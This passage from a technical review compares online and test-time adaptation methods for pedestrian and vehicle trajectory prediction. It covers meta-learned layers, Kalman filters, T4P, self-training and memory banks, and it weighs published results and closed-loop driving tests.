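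The 90% reduction is much larger than the one in the 20-pair table, where eight frames of history reduce the average ADE from Zara1 to Hotel by only 7%, from 0.56 m to 0.52 m, and FDE rises from 0.98 m to 1.02 m. A longer observation should help more, but a 90% cut from 0.56 m would leave an error of 6 cm over 4.8 s. The median may reflect people who are nearly standing still, for whom a small correction can remove most of the error. Many pedestrians in Hotel must be slow or stationary, given its low average speed. But mean FDE also fell to the oracle's level in this test, so the benefit wasn't limited to the median pedestrian.

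### From nuScenes to Lyft

The main vehicle test uses models trained on nuScenes and adapted to Lyft Level 5. Each forecast covers 6 s and uses up to 2 s of history. In the offline setting, the adaptive layer overtakes whole-model fine-tuning on negative log-likelihood after about 200 updates. Switching to gradient descent after the first 100 updates improves the result further. The other error measures, including ADE and FDE, follow a similar pattern.

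Fine-tuning the whole model online is slightly more accurate than updating only the last layer. However, Ivanovic and colleagues note that whole-model fine-tuning is too slow to run in real time, while the last-layer update comes close to its accuracy with far less computation.

This transfer changes the streets, map labels and sensors, and it also shortens the time between frames from 0.5 s to 0.1 s. A car moving at 2 m/s covers 1.0 m between nuScenes frames and 0.2 m between Lyft frames, the same mismatch as in the worked example. A model that has learned how much motion to expect in 0.5 s will predict too much in 0.1 s. Ivanovic and colleagues say this is why their forecasts overshoot without adaptation. After observing for 0.5 s, or about five Lyft frames, the model had adjusted to the new frame rate, and after 1 s its forecasts clustered tightly around the true path.

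A last layer is especially good at correcting the frame-rate mismatch, because much of the correction is to scale down every predicted movement. But a developer knows the frame rate in advance and could remove the mismatch without any learning by keeping every fifth Lyft frame. The nuScenes-to-Lyft results therefore show that the method adapts quickly to a large, consistent change, but not how much it helps with unfamiliar streets or driving habits. Repeating the test with Lyft at 2 Hz would separate that benefit from the frame-rate correction.

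### Calibration after offline updates

Ivanovic and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts stayed calibrated as the model learned. For each of several probability levels, they drew the region that should contain the true position with that probability and counted how often it did. If the 50% regions contain 70% of true positions, the model is underconfident. They plotted the observed frequencies against the predicted probabilities and measured calibration error as the area between this curve and the line of perfect agreement.

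When transferred from Zara1 to Hotel, the adaptive model was well calibrated at the start and remained so after 1,000 and 2,000 offline samples. Gradient fine-tuning also started out well calibrated but became less so as it overfit to the new data. The oracle was overconfident even though it was trained on Hotel.

When transferred from nuScenes to Lyft without updates, the model was overconfident. Its forecasts were widely spread but still missed the actual trajectories, presumably because they overshot. Last-layer updates steadily improved calibration, and switching to fine-tuning after 100 updates sped up the improvement. Fine-tuning alone changed calibration unpredictably.

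These tests cover offline updates, where data from many road users adjust one shared layer. Online updates are more likely to cause overconfidence, because consecutive frames from one road user share errors. The online gains in negative log-likelihood are encouraging, but that score combines accuracy with calibration, so the gains could come from accuracy alone.

### Computing cost

The update takes little compute partly because it treats each output dimension separately, which reduces inverting P to a division. The most compute-intensive step left is the product KΦS, and the number of operations it takes depends on the order of multiplication. For n weights, that number is proportional to n² if ΦS is computed first and n³ if KΦ is computed first. With 128 weights, n² is about 16,000 and n³ is about 2.1 million.

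The memory needed for each road user also stays the same however long the car observes them. With 128 weights for each of two outputs, the covariances hold about 33,000 numbers per road user, or 6.6 MB for 50 road users at four bytes per number. Methods that store past trajectories need more memory as they learn.

Making the forecast takes additional time because the decoder produces each path one step at a time. A graphics processor can compute many sampled paths at once, but it has to compute the steps within each path in order. Ivanovic and colleagues' appendix gives the number of operations, not the time in milliseconds, so it doesn't establish how many road users a car's computer could handle at ten frames per second.

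### A re-test at matching frame rates

*T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compared the adaptive layer with its own adaptation method. The layer was added to Forecast-MAE, a transformer predictor, with the settings from Ivanovic and colleagues' public code for the nuScenes-to-Lyft experiment. In the long-term tests, all the datasets had frames 0.5 s apart, so there was no change in frame rate to correct. The table gives minADE with six paths, in metres.

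| Transfer | Plain Forecast-MAE, not adapted | Adaptive layer, updates off | Adaptive layer, updates on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 1.122 | 1.787 | 1.462 |
| Waymo to Lyft | 0.621 | 1.322 | 0.977 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 1.153 | 1.618 | 1.495 |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 1.434 | 1.866 | 1.698 |

The updates reduce the error on every pair of datasets, by 8% to 26%, with an 18% reduction from nuScenes to Lyft. But adding the adaptive layer makes the starting model so much worse that the updates never bring its error down to that of the plain predictor. From nuScenes to Lyft, its error remains 30% higher, although its minFDE is about the same.

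With frames 0.1 s apart and forecasts of 3 s, the filter has many more observations to learn from. Across nine dataset pairs, the updates reduce the average error from 1.410 m to 0.601 m. The plain model averages 0.582 m, but the adaptive layer beats it on three of the pairs. From Lyft to Waymo, the adaptive layer's error of 0.414 m is the lowest of any method tested, including T4P. The 1.410 m average may be slightly off, because Park and colleagues report identical scores without updates for two different transfers, which looks like a copying error.

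They blame the weak starting model on the layer's random sampling, which tends to do worse than choosing a set of paths directly. That may be part of the reason, especially with only six paths, but the change of network could matter too. Ivanovic and colleagues designed the layer for a recurrent decoder that produces one step at a time and re-estimates the noise at each step, whereas Forecast-MAE normally outputs whole paths at once. The poor start may therefore be due more to this combination than to the original model, which did well on pedestrians even before any updates.

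This is still the best independent evidence on the updates themselves. They reduced error on all 13 pairs, including four where the frame rate almost certainly didn't cause the drop in accuracy, so they can correct more than a difference in timing. But the updates have more error to correct when the starting model is poor, and their 15% average improvement on the long-term pairs didn't make up for the accuracy lost by adding the layer.

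The re-test also raises doubts about whether the last layer needs meta-training. Another method in the comparison applies a Kalman-type update to the last layer of a normally trained network. Its error from nuScenes to Lyft is 1.006 m, lower than both the plain model's and the meta-learned layer's. The starting models differ too much for this result to show which update rule is better, and a fair test would run both rules on equally accurate networks.

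### Later versions of the idea

*Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) reduces the number of values that change during use. Its network has several last layers and learns online how to mix them, along with a bias for each output. With eight last layers and two outputs, only ten numbers would need updating, however many features the network has. The model predicts how the vehicle itself will respond on rough ground. This is easier in one respect than predicting what other drivers will do, because the model has access to the vehicle's steering and throttle commands but not to another driver's intentions.

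*MetaKoopman* (2026) places the learned distribution over a Koopman operator, a linear rule that moves a system's features forward in time, and updates that distribution from recent motion. The linear rule keeps the update simple, as in ALPaCA, and lets the model learn how the features evolve.

*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) tries to get around the limits of adapting only one layer. It tracks a few hidden variables with an extended Kalman filter, which handles non-linear systems, and a learned function turns those variables into changes to the model's parameters. Training runs through the whole sequence of updates, as in Ivanovic and colleagues' method, and also learns how the hidden variables should drift and how much to trust each observation. In principle, a few observations could then change more than the last layer, as long as the training sequences contain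 the kinds of change that occur later.

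## Other ways to adapt a predictor after training

Ivanovic and colleagues' adaptive last layer must be in place during training. Many other methods start from an already trained predictor. They may change one layer, the whole network, a small add-on or only the input. They also differ in what they use as the right answer when correcting the model.

### Labels arrive a few seconds late

A car that tracks other road users produces its own training data. If it forecasts a cyclist's path for the next 6 s, it can track the cyclist for those 6 s and compare the forecast with the actual path. Wang and colleagues therefore consider a small labelled sample, or a labelled stream, the most meaningful setting for adapting a predictor. In image recognition, by contrast, images are easy to collect but labels are hard to obtain.

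Experiments on recorded data can easily get the label delay wrong, because the recording already contains the future positions. *Training on the Future* (2026), an audit of adaptation methods for general time series, sets the rule that the full label for an H-step forecast becomes available only H steps later. It also tests a leaky version that updates after one step, for comparison. A 6 s forecast with frames 0.5 s apart has 12 steps, so the leaky version would train on 11 future positions.

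A method can use part of a label before the rest arrives. Two seconds after the forecast, four of the 12 positions are available, or three if the tracker takes an extra 0.5 s to deliver its output. These positions come from the tracker, so they contain its errors too.

### Filter updates for an ordinary network

Recursive least squares is one of the older ways to learn from such a stream. It fits a linear layer and updates it after each observation, with a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1. An observation from k steps ago has λᵏ times the weight of a new one, so with λ = 0.98, an observation from 50 steps ago has 36% of the weight.

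An extended Kalman filter also works when the output isn't linear in the weights, because it approximates the network as linear around its current weights. *Hierarchical Adaptable and Transferable Networks (HATN) for Driving Behavior Prediction* (2021) uses a version with forgetting factors. It treats the weights θ as a hidden state that drifts:

- θ(t) = θ(t − 1) + ω
- y(t) = f(θ(t), s(t)) + u

Here s is the recent motion, f is the network, y is the path the tracker recorded, and ω and u are Gaussian noise. The basic form of the correction is the same as for the meta-learned layer, except that J, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, replaces the features Φ.

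Suppose a network with one weight predicts a movement of w² metres per frame. At w = 1 it predicts 1 m, but the car moves 0.2 m. The derivative J is 2, and if the weight and the noise each have a variance of 0.25, the gain is 0.4. The update lowers w to 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the next prediction is 0.46 m.

HATN assumes that the noise terms in this filter are independent and identically distributed, because their correlations are unknown. The meta-learned layer instead starts with a covariance learned from many drivers.

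HATN also uses two networks, one to predict the road user's goal and one to predict the path to it. The filter updates only the path network. *Online Adaptation of Neural Network Models by Modified Extended Kalman Filter* (2021) uses the same design. The update can correct the predicted speed of a driver approaching a junction, but not a wrong prediction of which exit the driver will take.

That may explain why the benefit is mostly short-term. Wang and colleagues report that HATN's updates improve forecasts in unseen scenarios, particularly over short horizons. Two of the review's authors also worked on the filter method, so an independent test is useful.

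Park and colleagues applied the filter to the last layer of Forecast-MAE. With frames 0.1 s apart and forecasts of 3 s, it cut minADE by 14% to 52% on three dataset pairs. With frames 0.5 s apart and forecasts of 6 s, it cut minADE by 9% from nuScenes to Lyft and by 4% from Waymo to Lyft, but raised it by about 2% on both pairs with nuScenes as the target. They attribute the weaker results on the 6 s forecasts to the filter taking fewer steps.

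They also tried labels that covered only the first half of the forecast, but on seven dataset pairs minFDE stayed identical to the unadapted model's to three decimal places. This is probably because Forecast-MAE outputs the whole path at once, with separate last-layer weights for each future position, so a label for the first half never affects the weights that set the endpoint. A decoder that builds the path step by step wouldn't have this problem, since all steps share the same weights.

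### Training for a useful gradient step

MAML, the gradient-based meta-learning method that Harrison and colleagues compared with ALPaCA, looks for starting weights that a few gradient steps can improve a lot. Wang and colleagues give its two steps. For each task i, such as one driver or one city, the inner step simulates adaptation:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer step then chooses the θ that minimises the total loss after adaptation, Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

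In an invented example, one parameter, θ, has to serve two groups of drivers. The loss is ½θ² for cautious drivers and 2(θ − 1)² for assertive ones, and the step size α is 0.2. One gradient step covers 20% of the distance to the best θ for a cautious driver, but 80% for an assertive one.

| Training | Starting θ | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
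| MAML | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.06 |

MAML starts close to the value for cautious drivers because it can quickly correct the error for assertive ones. This makes its forecast much worse before any update. On the road, the car must use that initial forecast for every driver who has just come into view, unless it has already adapted to the city.

MetaTraj shortens the wait before an update by splitting the observed history into two parts and treating the later part as the answer. With 2 s of history, it could predict the last second from the first and update immediately. Its inner step changes only the decoder, while the outer step trains the whole network on the normal forecasting task. (MetaTra, despite the similar name, keeps the model fixed after training.) Like the adaptive layer's one-step updates, MetaTraj's updates are better at correcting for a driver's pace than at learning local driving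 customs.

Moon and Seo, who predict human motion for robots that work with people, adapt even less of the model. Their inner step fits a short list of numbers describing one person, and the outer step trains an encoder shared across people.

### T4P: reconstruction and a memory for each road user

T4P also keeps a list of numbers for each road user, but it updates the whole network as well. Earlier online methods for trajectory prediction mostly changed only the last layer, because updating the deeper layers with only a few delayed labels can easily damage the network. Park and colleagues designed T4P to solve this problem.

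T4P adds a reconstruction task. It takes a stretch of traffic whose future the car has now observed, and hides the future of some road users, the past of the rest, and some of the lane centrelines. The network has to fill in what is hidden, which requires it to relate road users to each other and to the road. T4P trains on this reconstruction error and the normal forecast error together. The reconstruction still needs the true future, so it doesn't remove the delay.

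The memory works like this:

1. A new road user gets a token, a list of 128 numbers, copied from the average for its class, such as cars or pedestrians.
2. The network adds the token to its encoding of that road user.
3. Each update changes the token along with the shared weights, but with a learning rate 50 times as high.
4. At the end of a scene, T4P averages the tokens in each class and uses the averages to start the next scene.

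The table gives minADE in metres over six predicted paths. The unadapted model was also trained on reconstruction, so its scores differ slightly from those of the plain Forecast-MAE.

| Transfer | Frame interval | Not adapted | Kalman filter | T4P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTERACTION to nuScenes | 0.1 s | 1.116 | 0.892 | 0.537 |
| INTERACTION to Lyft | 0.1 s | 1.553 | 0.746 | 0.391 |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 0.1 s | 0.472 | 0.405 | 0.336 |
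| nuScenes to Lyft | 0.5 s | 1.108 | 1.006 | 0.776 |
| Waymo to Lyft | 0.5 s | 0.638 | 0.615 | 0.549 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 0.5 s | 1.091 | 1.117 | 0.996 |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 0.5 s | 1.398 | 1.426 | 1.254 |

T4P improves results for every source-target pair, by between 9% and 75%. The largest gains are from INTERACTION, which has only 16.5 hours of drone recordings. The gains from Waymo are 14% and 9%, so a large and varied source leaves less for T4P to correct. T4P improves single-path error as well as the best of six paths. From nuScenes to Lyft, single-path error falls from 2.55 m for the plain model to 1.92 m. Without a model trained on the target for comparison, it's unclear how much of the gap T4P closes.

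Tests from nuScenes to Lyft show when reconstruction matters.

| Layers updated | Delayed labels only | Delayed labels and reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| Decoder and encoder | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| All layers | 0.942 | 0.776 |

Training on reconstruction as well as labels barely helps when T4P updates only the decoder. When T4P updates the whole model, training on labels alone gives worse results than updating only the decoder, but adding reconstruction gives better ones.

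The tokens matter about as much. Without them, the full method reaches 0.932 m on this pair, so they account for almost half of the improvement. The decoder-only scores are better than 0.932 m, which suggests that those runs also used the tokens. If so, tokens and ordinary delayed labels provide about three-quarters of T4P's gain on this pair, without any reconstruction at test time.

T4P needs time to train each car's token. A car that stays in view for less than 6 s never provides a full 6 s label, and the tokens helped less when Park and colleagues shortened the scenes. The token also depends on the tracker, because if the tracker loses a car and gives it a new identity, T4P restarts that car's token from the class average.

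The comparison probably favors T4P slightly. Park and colleagues tried 25 combinations of how much to hide and scored them on the INTERACTION-to-Lyft transfer. Errors ranged from 0.390 m to 0.567 m, with a median of 0.443 m, and the main reported result, 0.391 m, is the second best. The other methods mostly kept settings from their own public code, and the meta-learned last layer started from a much weaker network. But even the worst of the 25 combinations beats the Kalman filter's 0.746 m, so tuning can't explain all of T4P's lead on this pair.

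T4P kept up with ten frames per second on one workstation graphics card while updating at every opportunity. Updating a twentieth as often raised the speed to 24.2 frames per second but roughly doubled the error, from 0.39 m to 0.81 m. The filter ran at 3.3 frames per second with an error of 0.75 m. These speeds are optimistic because a car's computer would also have to run perception and planning. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses test-time adaptation for systems that go from sensor data to a driving plan.

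### Looking up similar cases

A predictor can also use new data without changing any weights. MANTRA, a memory-based predictor that Wang and colleagues describe, stores past cases along with what happened next. For a new case, it retrieves the most similar stored cases and gives their outcomes to the network as extra input. It is more likely to store cases that the model predicted badly, since those contain information the weights lack.

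Retrieving stored cases could suit local customs better than a token for each driver. After a car has recorded several Pittsburgh drivers turning left ahead of oncoming traffic, it can retrieve those turns when the next driver reaches the junction. Retrieval only works if the stored cases resemble the new one in the features that matter, so OML-PTP, a later version, learns how to measure similarity. OATMem, which works on video, keeps the memory small by discarding the oldest cases.

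TrajICL, the pedestrian predictor from 2025, also takes example trajectories as part of its input. With both in-context examples and memory banks, a developer can undo the adaptation by deleting the examples. But the network has to learn how to use examples during training, and it may not use them well if they are unlike any it trained on.

### Small add-on layers

If a developer can collect recordings before deployment, they can use them to train low-rank adapters, which have few weights. The developer freezes a trained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Retraining a 256 × 256 matrix means adjusting 65,536 weights. An adapter with a 256 × 4 matrix B and a 4 × 256 matrix A has only 2,048, which reduces its capacity to overfit a small sample.

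MoSA puts such adapters in the encoder, which processes the scene, whereas fine-tuning often changes only the final layers. Wang and colleagues report that MoSA did better than fine-tuning either the whole model or the last layer. MoSA has separate encoders for the map and for road users. With very few target examples, putting adapters only in the encoder where most of the shift occurred worked better than putting them in both. It therefore helps developers to know whether the target data differs mainly in its roads or in its drivers.

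### Self-training on the model's own forecasts

Other methods assume that the developer has short histories from the target dataset but not the futures that followed. The model forecasts those futures and is then trained on its own forecasts, known as pseudo-labels. T-GNN also uses only the histories from the target, but it aligns source and target features instead.

*STraj* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to move predictors between Miami and Pittsburgh within the first Argoverse dataset, which keeps the sensors and format the same. In each training round, the model forecasts a path for every road user in the target city. STraj keeps a path as a label only if it closely matches one from an earlier round and the model gives it fairly high confidence. It also trains the network to produce similar features for road users with similar paths, whichever city they are in.

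The table gives minADE in metres for 3 s forecasts. The last column shows how much STraj closes the gap in error between the unadapted model and one trained on the target city.

| Transfer | Predictor | Paths | Not adapted | STraj | Trained on target | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami to Pittsburgh | LaneGCN | 1 | 2.32 | 1.96 | 1.50 | 44% |
| Miami to Pittsburgh | LaneGCN | 6 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 17% |
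| Miami to Pittsburgh | HPNet | 1 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 77% |
| Miami to Pittsburgh | HPNet | 6 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | LaneGCN | 1 | 2.68 | 2.89 | 1.72 | −22% |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | LaneGCN | 6 | 2.08 | 1.41 | 0.87 | 56% |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | HPNet | 1 | 2.74 | 2.56 | 1.64 | 16% |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | HPNet | 6 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 60% |

STraj usually helps, but it makes forecasts in Miami worse when LaneGCN predicts a single path. Part of the reason may be that it uses cosine similarity to check whether two paths match, which compares direction and ignores overall size. A straight path at 5 m/s perfectly matches one in the same direction at 10 m/s, so the check can't detect errors in predicted speed. Zhang and colleagues also tested Euclidean distance, which did slightly worse (2.02 m against 1.96 m in the transfer from Miami to Pittsburgh).

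A more basic problem is that a model's forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. In the invented left-turn example, a model trained in Boston assigns a 10% probability to the turning driver going first. Its most likely forecast is always that the driver waits, so every pseudo-label is "waits". Training on these labels would push the 10% towards zero, although the true rate in Pittsburgh is 60%.

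Poibrenski, Nozarian and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-aware pseudo labels for domain adaptation in pedestrian trajectory prediction*, tried to limit such damage by giving uncertain labels less weight. The labels come from a teacher network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. They run the teacher 20 times with dropout, pick one of the forecasts at random as the label, and weight it by the inverse of the variance across the runs. A label with a variance of 0.01 counts 25 times as much as one with a variance of 0.25.

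They tested this on the 20 ETH/UCY pairs, scoring the best of 20 paths.

| Version | Average ADE (m) |
| --- | --- |
| SGNet, trained on the source | 0.69 |
| With dropout for the 20 forecasts | 0.65 |
| With self-training as well | 0.60 |
| With rotated copies of the source data as well | 0.39 |
| Trained on source and labelled target data | 0.25 |

Most of the gain comes with the rotated copies, which need no target data. People in the ETH scene walk mainly along a different axis from those in the other scenes, and rotating the source paths by up to 60° in either direction stops the model from relying on one axis. Poibrenski and colleagues didn't test rotation without self-training, so the benefit of each may depend on the other. Many forecasts in the plots have low variance but high error, and these would count heavily in training.

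Training on real futures still works much better than training on pseudo-labels. It brings the average down to 0.25 m here and beats STraj in all eight of its tests. As with T-GNN, the missing futures are usually easy to record, so self-training solves a problem that developers seldom have. It makes more sense where tracks break off early, for example when sensors keep losing people in a crowd.

### When the vehicle adapts to itself

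*MetaKoopman*, which often appears alongside these methods, forecasts how a truck will respond to its own controls, not what other drivers will do. The truck can check a forecast of its next state by measuring that state one time step later, whereas it takes several seconds to check a prediction of what other road users will do.

On recordings of a 37.5-ton truck on snow and ice, MetaKoopman, which updates by an exact formula, had a prediction error of 0.060, compared with 0.089 for a Bayesian version of MAML and 0.092 for another gradient-based learner. A neural differential equation that didn't adapt scored 0.093, so the two gradient-based methods gained little or nothing over it. The models also differ in structure, so the update rule may not explain all of MetaKoopman's advantage. MetaKoopman adapts quickly partly because it updates only the linear motion rule and assumes the encoder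 can stay fixed. That assumption suits a change of road surface better than a change in local driving customs.

### Forgetting and bad tracks

An update that improves a predictor in one place can make it less accurate in another. AutoBot, for example, lost accuracy on Waymo after Feng and colleagues continued its training on Argoverse 2. A car that adapts in the city and then joins a motorway could have the same problem within an hour. Wang and colleagues note that evaluations of online adaptation methods measure only accuracy on the new data. T4P, for instance, carries its updated weights from scene to scene, but its scores don't include accuracy on the source data after adaptation.

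One remedy is to keep some old data and train on it along with the new data. CLTP-MAN, a pedestrian predictor, stores 1% of the trajectories from each earlier task. LoRD, which adapts prediction, planning and control together using low-rank layers, got its best results with a mix of 25% source and 75% target data.

D-GSM, a driving method, instead blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored cases. Suppose the gradient is (1, −2) on new data and (1, 2) on the stored cases. Their dot product is −3, so a small descent step using only the new-data gradient would raise the loss on the stored cases. Removing the conflicting part of that gradient leaves (1.6, −0.8), which has a dot product of zero with the stored-case gradient. A small descent step using this result should still lower the loss on the new data and leave the loss on the stored cases roughly unchanged.

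Other methods reduce forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. Adapters and memory banks are a simpler solution if the main network stays frozen, because switching them off restores the original model exactly.

Bad tracks are harder to guard against, because a tracking error looks like surprising behaviour. The one-weight filter from the last section predicted that a slow car would move 1.0 m per frame, and it had a gain of 0.5. If the tracker jumps to a neighbouring car and records a movement of 5.0 m, a single update raises the predicted movement to 3.0 m. A rule that ignored errors of more than three standard deviations would reject this one, which is 5.7 out, but it would also ignore the error produced when a driver really does brake unexpectedly hard.

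Wang and colleagues describe an earlier predictor from the T4P group that trains on several datasets, with a noise module for each. The module assigns more noise to measurements that look like outliers, so errors such as swapped identities affect the model less. Park and colleagues tested T4P on the tracks supplied with each dataset, many of which offline software or human annotators had cleaned up with hindsight. Rerunning T4P on the output of a live tracker, with its lost identities and position errors, would show how much of the gain remains.

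### The methods compared

| Method | Target data needed | What changes | Delay | Reported gain | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalman filter on an ordinary last layer | Stream of tracked paths | Last decoder layer | Full forecast length | minADE from 52% lower to 2% higher | Worse on two of seven dataset pairs |
| T4P | Stream of tracked paths | All layers, plus a token per road user | Full forecast length | minADE 9% to 75% lower | Token restarts if the tracker loses the road user |
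| Memory bank (MANTRA) | Past cases with outcomes | Stored examples | Until each outcome is known | No figure in Wang and colleagues' review | Little help without similar past cases |
| Low-rank adapters (MoSA) | Small labelled sample | Added encoder layers | None in use; adapts beforehand | Better than fine-tuning all layers or the last one | Adapters in both encoders do worse with few examples |
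| STraj | Histories without futures | Whole network | None in use; adapts beforehand | 16% to 77% of the gap closed in seven of eight tests | Worse in the eighth test |
| Uncertainty-weighted pseudo-labels | Histories without futures | Whole network | None in use; adapts beforehand | ADE from 0.69 m to 0.39 m, mostly after adding rotation | Some confident labels are wrong |
| MetaKoopman | The vehicle's own recent motion | Linear motion rule | One time step | Error 33% lower than Bayesian MAML's | Doesn't predict other road users |

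## Closed-loop tests of prediction under shift

The adaptation methods described so far reduce errors on recorded data, but this doesn't show that they make a car drive more safely. Wang and colleagues note that a better prediction module may not improve the whole driving system, especially when researchers train and score it in isolation. Closed-loop tests check whether it does by letting a planner act on the forecasts, usually in a simulator.

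### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows how other people responded to the way the recording car drove. Suppose that car slowed at a merge and a van moved in ahead of it. A planner that expected the van to wait would have kept the car at the same speed. The van's driver might then have waited, or might have pulled in and forced the car to brake hard. The recording shows that the forecast was wrong, but not what would have happened if the car had acted on it.

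Displacement error also gives every metre the same weight. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 m between them. A forecast that puts the cyclist 1 m too far along the road has the same error as one that puts the cyclist 1 m too far to the side, away from the car. The first hardly changes the planner's decision, but with the second, the planner may use a gap of 2.5 m and make the car pass much too fast.

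### Dataset error against driving performance

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Tran, Wu and colleagues compared eight predictors, from constant velocity to neural networks that use the map. They trained the learned ones on data from SUMMIT, a simulator with real road layouts and simulated road users who react to the autonomous car. They then used each predictor to help drive the car through 50 scenes in the same simulator, so the experiment did not involve a change of dataset.

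The tests used two planners. RVO avoids the predicted paths without accounting for uncertainty, while DESPOT searches through many possible futures. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness. Because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, the safety part measures how often the car came within 1 m of another road user.

ADE on the recorded data had no significant relationship with the driving score, and with DESPOT, less accurate predictors tended to get higher scores. But when the team measured ADE during the simulated drives, lower error was associated with better driving. They call the difference between recorded and actual driving conditions the dynamics gap, and estimate that it accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT.

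These percentages describe changes in a correlation coefficient, which would be −1 if lower error always meant proportionally better driving. The paper's figures imply that the correlation moves from about 0 to −0.77 for RVO, and from +0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT, when ADE comes from the drives instead of the recorded data. With only eight predictors, chance would produce a correlation as strong as 0.51 about one time in five. Scoring the best of several paths instead of a single path shifts the RVO correlation by another 0.70. The two RVO shifts add up to more than the entire mismatch, so the percentages aren't shares of a whole.

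Prediction error measured during a drive comes from the same runs as the driving score, so a developer can't use it to choose a predictor before those runs. Poor driving may also make traffic harder to predict, which would explain some of the correlation between prediction error and driving score.

Computing time had a clearer effect. DESPOT runs the predictor repeatedly as it searches, so a slow predictor leaves less time to find a good plan. The table gives driving scores with DESPOT when it plans in real time and when it has 10 or 30 times as long.

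| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

HiVT needs 30 times as long to match the driving performance that constant-velocity prediction achieves in real time. Online adaptation adds computation time for updates on top of forecasting, so a method like T4P could lower prediction error without improving the driving of a planner like DESPOT.

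### Driving in an unfamiliar dataset

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) did change datasets between training and testing. They trained MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts, then tested them in closed-loop driving in nuPlan. This shift is milder than a move to a new city, since nuPlan and nuScenes both include Boston and Singapore.

The team chose 50 scenes in which the car and another road user were due to reach the point where their paths cross within 3 s of each other. The other road users replay their recorded motion, which keeps the comparison between predictors fair. But they can't respond by braking or giving way if the car does something new, so the test is only partly closed-loop.

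One planner, MPCC, uses only the most probable path for each road user. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner, which prepares separate plans for different predicted paths but keeps their first moments identical so the car can wait to see which paths the road users take. NuPlan scores each scene from 0 to 1 and gives 0 for an at-fault collision or for leaving the drivable area. The table also gives the error during the drives and the collision rates.

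| Predictor | minADE, six paths (m) | MPCC score | MPCC collisions | RBMPCC score | RBMPCC collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52 | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

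With MTR as the predictor, replacing the MPCC planner with the contingency planner raises the score by 0.121. Keeping MPCC and replacing MTR with perfect forecasts raises it by only 0.049. A developer using MTR with MPCC would therefore have improved the score more by changing the planner than by removing every prediction error.

Accuracy still matters with the contingency planner, where perfect forecasts beat every predictor and simple motion rules do worst. It matters less between those extremes, where MTR-Mini scores higher than MTR despite having 86% fewer parameters and slightly larger errors. Bouzidi and colleagues find that driving with this planner does not get noticeably worse until the average error in a scene reaches about 1.3 m. An adaptation method that cuts the error from 0.9 m to 0.7 m might therefore change little, while one that cuts it from 3 m to 1 m could help a lot.

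The test has too few scenes to rank the predictors by collision rate. Each scene counts for 2%, so with the contingency planner, MTR and MTR-Mini differ by only three collisions, four against one.

Forecasts that jump from one frame to the next also seemed to hurt MPCC. AutoBot's forecasts moved about twice as much between frames as MTR's, and AutoBot had the lowest MPCC score of the full-size models. Tran and colleagues, who used different planners, found only a weak link between frame-to-frame stability and driving performance. Stability matters for online adaptation because every update to the weights can move a forecast even if nothing in the scene has changed.

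### Trusting the most pessimistic model

The drives in nuPlan used fixed predictors and no warning signal. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built uncertainty into the planning itself. Their method, robust imitative planning, learns plans for the vehicle itself and doesn't forecast other road users separately. An ensemble of networks learns from an expert's driving, and each network k gives a log-likelihood, log q_k(y | x), that the expert would follow plan y in scene x. The planner then looks for the plan that maximises

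min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y)

The first term is the plan's lowest score across the networks. The second is higher for plans that end near the goal G. Another version replaces the minimum with the average over the networks. The table shows how choosing the minimum or the average can change the result, using invented log-likelihoods for three plans that all reach the goal.

| Plan at a roundabout | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Minimum | Variance |
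| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive straight on | −1 | −3 | −14 | −6 | −14 | 33 |
| Cut the corner | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 | 8 |
| Follow the curve slowly | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The car would drive straight on if it used network 1 alone and cut the corner if it used the average across networks. The pessimistic planner follows the curve because that is the only plan to which no network assigns a very low likelihood. The variance across networks also serves as the warning signal.

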